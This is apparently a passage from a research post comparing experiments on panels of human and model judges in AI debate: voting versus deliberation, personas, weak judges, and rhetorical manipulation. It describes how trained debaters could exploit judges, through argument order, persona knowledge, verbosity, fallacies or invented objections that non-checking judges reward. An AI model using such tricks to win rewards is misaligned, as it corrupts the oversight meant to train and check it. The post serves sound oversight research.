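The human votes are slightly artificial because people voted individually. The researchers afterwards sorted those who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three.

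| Judges | Decision rule | Before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people | Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| 3 people | Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| 2 to 4 people | Deliberation | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| 3 uniform models | Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| 3 uniform models | Weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| 7 uniform models | Majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
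| 7 uniform models | Weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| 3 uniform models | Deliberation, must agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 uniform models | Deliberation | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 uniform models | Deliberation | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 diverse models | Deliberation | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 diverse models | Deliberation | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The figures for deliberation without forced agreement are averages over individual judges, while the others count one verdict per panel.

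Debate raised the people's accuracy by 19.4 percentage points under both voting rules, and both gains were statistically significant. Weighting votes by confidence added little, since the difference between 62.5% and 65.3% is two groups out of 72.

Voting also makes the benefit of debate look larger than it was for individuals. The 216 people in these groups became only 13 points more accurate on average. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is below p when p is under a half and above p when p is over a half. Debate moved people from mostly wrong to mostly right, so voting lowered the accuracy measured before debate and raised the accuracy measured after it.

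No voting rule significantly improved the accuracy of model panels. After the debate, three-judge panels were right 95.5% of the time when two judges held the true belief and 12.1% of the time when two held the false one. Changing one judge's belief moved the panel's accuracy by 83 points, whereas reading the debate moved it by about 3 points on average. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven also made no significant difference, which is unsurprising when copies of one model provide few independent judgments.

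Confidence was a useful guide to people's accuracy. Participants who reported a confidence of at least 75 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole sample. For the model judges, confidence mostly reflected the planted belief. It was 10 points higher when an answer fitted the belief but only 3.5 points higher when the answer was correct. Judges with the false belief were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. Weighting rewards by confidence therefore looks risky with model judges, because it may give less weight to misinformed judges' correct answers than to their wrong ones.

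### When judges confer

Deliberation raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Uniform panels' accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance, but the 8.9-point difference between the two changes was significant. With three judges, the difference was 4.1 points and not significant. Reading the debate had lowered the diverse seven-judge panels' accuracy by 3 points, so debate and deliberation together raised it by only 3.

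Judges in uniform panels tended to give in to the majority. In three-judge panels, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time during deliberation, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answer 54% of the time. Minority judges with the true belief also gave up correct answers more often than those with the false belief adopted them. The reverse was true in diverse seven-judge panels, where minority judges with the true belief gave up correct answers 11% of the time and those with the false belief adopted them 28% of the time.

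The experiment can't show whether mixing models makes judges better at recognising good arguments. The diverse panels differed from the uniform ones in both model and persona, so either could have caused the improvement. The diverse panels were also more accurate before the debate, by about 9 points with three judges and 11 with seven, and were least affected by the false beliefs. Some of their judges probably still knew the right answer and told the others. This wouldn't help on questions where none of the judges knows the answer.

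Carro and colleagues did not test voting with diverse panels. Voting would have been the closest match to a judge population, in which judges normally score debates without conferring. The diverse judges gave individual verdicts before they deliberated, so the existing data would be enough to compute their majority votes.

Letting judges confer could also make judge hacking easier. Suppose a trick wins over three judges out of five. Averaging the five independent verdicts gives the debater 0.6, but if the judges confer and the other two give in to the majority, the debater gets 1. Independent verdicts look safer for training and take less compute.

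### What a persona changes

Personas are the easiest way to create many judges from one model, so it matters whether they change the model's errors or only its stated beliefs. Carro and colleagues tested this most directly on three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B).

Stating a belief in the system prompt made the judges' first answers match that belief 76.3% of the time. Adding a demographic persona raised this to 77.9%, but the difference was not significant. The researchers also tried persona capping, which changes the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. They measured how that activity shifted when the model played a character, such as an astronomer or someone afraid of flying, and kept it from dropping below a set level in that direction. Used alone, persona capping produced the intended belief only 58.0% of the time. All three methods together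 reached 79.0%.

Personas had little effect on how judges responded to the debates either. Among judges with the true belief, adding a persona changed accuracy after the debate by at most one point in each model. Among judges with the false belief, accuracy was 3.5 to 7.8 points lower with a persona, so the persona may have made them slightly less likely to abandon that belief.

These models also had a much larger flaw. They favoured whichever argument came first, whatever belief the judge had. Without a planted belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Both models therefore chose the first side about 70% of the time. With planted beliefs, including those combined with personas or capping, Llama chose it about 63% of the time and Gemma about 68%.

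For anyone training AI debaters, this is the most discouraging result about personas. A hundred Gemma personas might start with very different opinions and still all favor whichever argument comes first. Showing each debate in both orders corrects this bias, but other flaws in how the model reads arguments may be harder to correct.

Changing the underlying model made more difference. After debates, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while that of GPT-5.2 judges fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judges also moved further towards their assigned belief, whether it was true or false. The same instruction can apparently make one model more open to persuasion than another.

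*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to personas. Judges assessed claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o judges received personas based on the participants in a parallel experiment with people, including their age, education, politics and views on vaccines and masks. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for people.

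The personas clearly changed which claims GPT-4o got wrong, but they did not bring its verdicts closer to those of the human judges. In debates, judges with personas agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for default judges. More accurate judges should agree with people more often simply because both are right about more of the same claims. A rough estimate that corrects for this, using Goel and colleagues' measure, suggests that the personas made GPT-4o's mistakes less like people's. Persona judges score 0.12 and default judges 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

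The type of belief may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, someone who thinks exascale computers don't exist has almost no choice in how to judge the question about Frontier. Rahman and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that masks work but still has to decide whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones, so the arguments can still matter. Rahman and colleagues didn't test the demographic details and the pandemic beliefs separately, so it is unclear why personas raised accuracy.

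Accuracy was 78.5% when debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they didn't, so knowing it did no obvious harm. But nobody had trained these debaters to exploit this information, and the advantage of recognising a judge would presumably grow with practice.

Personas seem most useful when the designer is worried about judges' opinions on a subject. If the worry is that debaters will exploit length, order or tone, the designer should first check whether different personas respond differently to those features. Rewriting a few debates to vary them and showing each version to every persona would be enough for a first test.

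### Which weak judges to admit

A varied population will probably include some small or unreliable judges, because they are cheap or make unusual mistakes. Elasky and colleagues provide some evidence about when such judges are useful. They compared two ways of helping a weak judge decide whether a stronger model's answer was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model argued for its own answer. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and explained why.

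They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly. Debate helped in three of the five pairings.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
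| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 points |

The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With a simpler one, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

The judges that could solve the fewest problems benefited about as much as any others. The tasks differ, so the solve rates aren't strictly comparable, but being unable to solve a problem doesn't seem a good reason to exclude a judge. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if the critic gave an input on which a program should fail, the judge could work through the program on that input.

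In the other two pairings, the critic had no clear advantage. The judges also checked much less once there was a critic, and tended to summarise its disagreement as if it were testimony. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

When debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. This is valuable for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards bad reasoning, which is worse than withholding a reward from a correct answer.

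A judge that doesn't check claims can harm a population of judges by rewarding bluffing. Suppose four judges side with a sound objection 90% of the time and an invented one 20% of the time, while a fifth sides with either 80% of the time. On average, the population sides with sound objections 88% of the time and invented ones 32% of the time, so it still favours honesty. But a critic facing a correct solution can only invent objections, and the fifth judge raises the critic's average reward for doing so from 0.20 to 0.32. If three of the five judges were like the fifth, that reward would be 0.56, and the critic would beat correct solutions more than half the time.

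The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking both conditions before using debate to produce rewards on a new kind of problem. For a judge population, the designer would have to check each candidate judge separately, for example by showing it the same solutions with sound objections, with invented objections and with none. The designer should probably exclude a candidate that reacts the same way to sound and invented objections, however unusual its errors are.

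Accuracy before a debate is a poor substitute for this test. When Carro and colleagues gave Gemma no planted belief, it was right 72.3% of the time before reading a debate and 47.5% afterwards, averaged over both orders. Adding Gemma to a population of judges would mostly add noise, and showing it both orders wouldn't restore the information it lost.

### Rhetoric that works on people

Human judges benefited from debate more reliably than models did, but rhetoric could still sway them. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, manipulated arguments moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, which gives some idea of how much of this weakness would remain if people joined the population of judges.

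Each debate about a detective story had six turns. Each side described the case, then accused its suspect, then rebutted the other side. The researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal and left the opening descriptions unchanged. The table gives the estimated shift towards the rewritten side for each device.

| Device | What the rewritten side did | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length and added a supporting reason | 11.1 points |
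| Anchoring | Changed where information appeared, so that early framing would influence later judgments | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | Used technical, legal or professional-sounding language | 7.2 points |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning such as straw men and false dilemmas | 7.1 points |

These differences are too uncertain to rank the devices. The plan assigned about 80 people to each one, and the 95% interval for fallacies ran from −3.9 to 18.0 points, compared with 2.9 to 14.2 points for all four devices together. The result for verbosity is also hard to interpret, because a judge can fairly consider an extra reason.

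The opponent's turns stayed the same as in the original debate, so the opponent could not point out a false dilemma or complain about padding. A trained critic could do so and would be rewarded for it, so the figures may overstate how well these devices work against an active opponent. However, the effect remained even though participants earned a bonus for naming the real culprit.

A majority vote amplifies weaknesses that human jurors share, just as it does with models. If a manipulation raises each juror's chance of choosing the manipulated side from 50% to 58.6%, and jurors vote independently, the chance that a majority chooses that side rises to 62.8% on a panel of three and 68.3% on a panel of seven.

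### The argument for diverse juries

Carro and colleagues describe a theoretical argument from *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) that a diverse jury could make systematic errors harder to exploit in recursive debates, which break a hard question into simpler ones. But Voudouris and colleagues warn that majority voting preserves an error that most jurors share, and that enlarging such a jury doesn't help.

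Diversity could greatly reduce a panel's error rate by making its jurors less likely to be wrong on the same questions. If each juror is wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% of questions and a majority of seven on about 0.3%. If all the jurors are wrong on the same questions, the rate stays at 10%. Real panels would fall somewhere in between, and panels of model judges would probably be undesirably close to 10%.

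Even 0.3% may be too much if debaters can steer towards the questions that fool most of the jury. Carro and colleagues say that Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial to have robustness on the worst claims a debater could reach.

A smaller error rate could still help other defences. Irving's protocol lets an opponent overwrite a fraction ε of the judge's answers. If a jury is wrong less often than a single judge on the questions that trained debaters ask, the designer could choose a smaller ε, so that a dishonest opponent could overwrite fewer correct answers.

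Voudouris, Witte and Akata also ask whether juries should combine people and models. Models are cheaper than people, and people seem likely to make different mistakes from models. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person deliberated with two model judges, one with a true belief and the other with a false belief. The people's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after deliberation, but neither increase was significant. The accuracy of the models with the true belief fell from 98.8% to 88.4% during deliberation, which suggests that a mixed jury should vote before its members talk.
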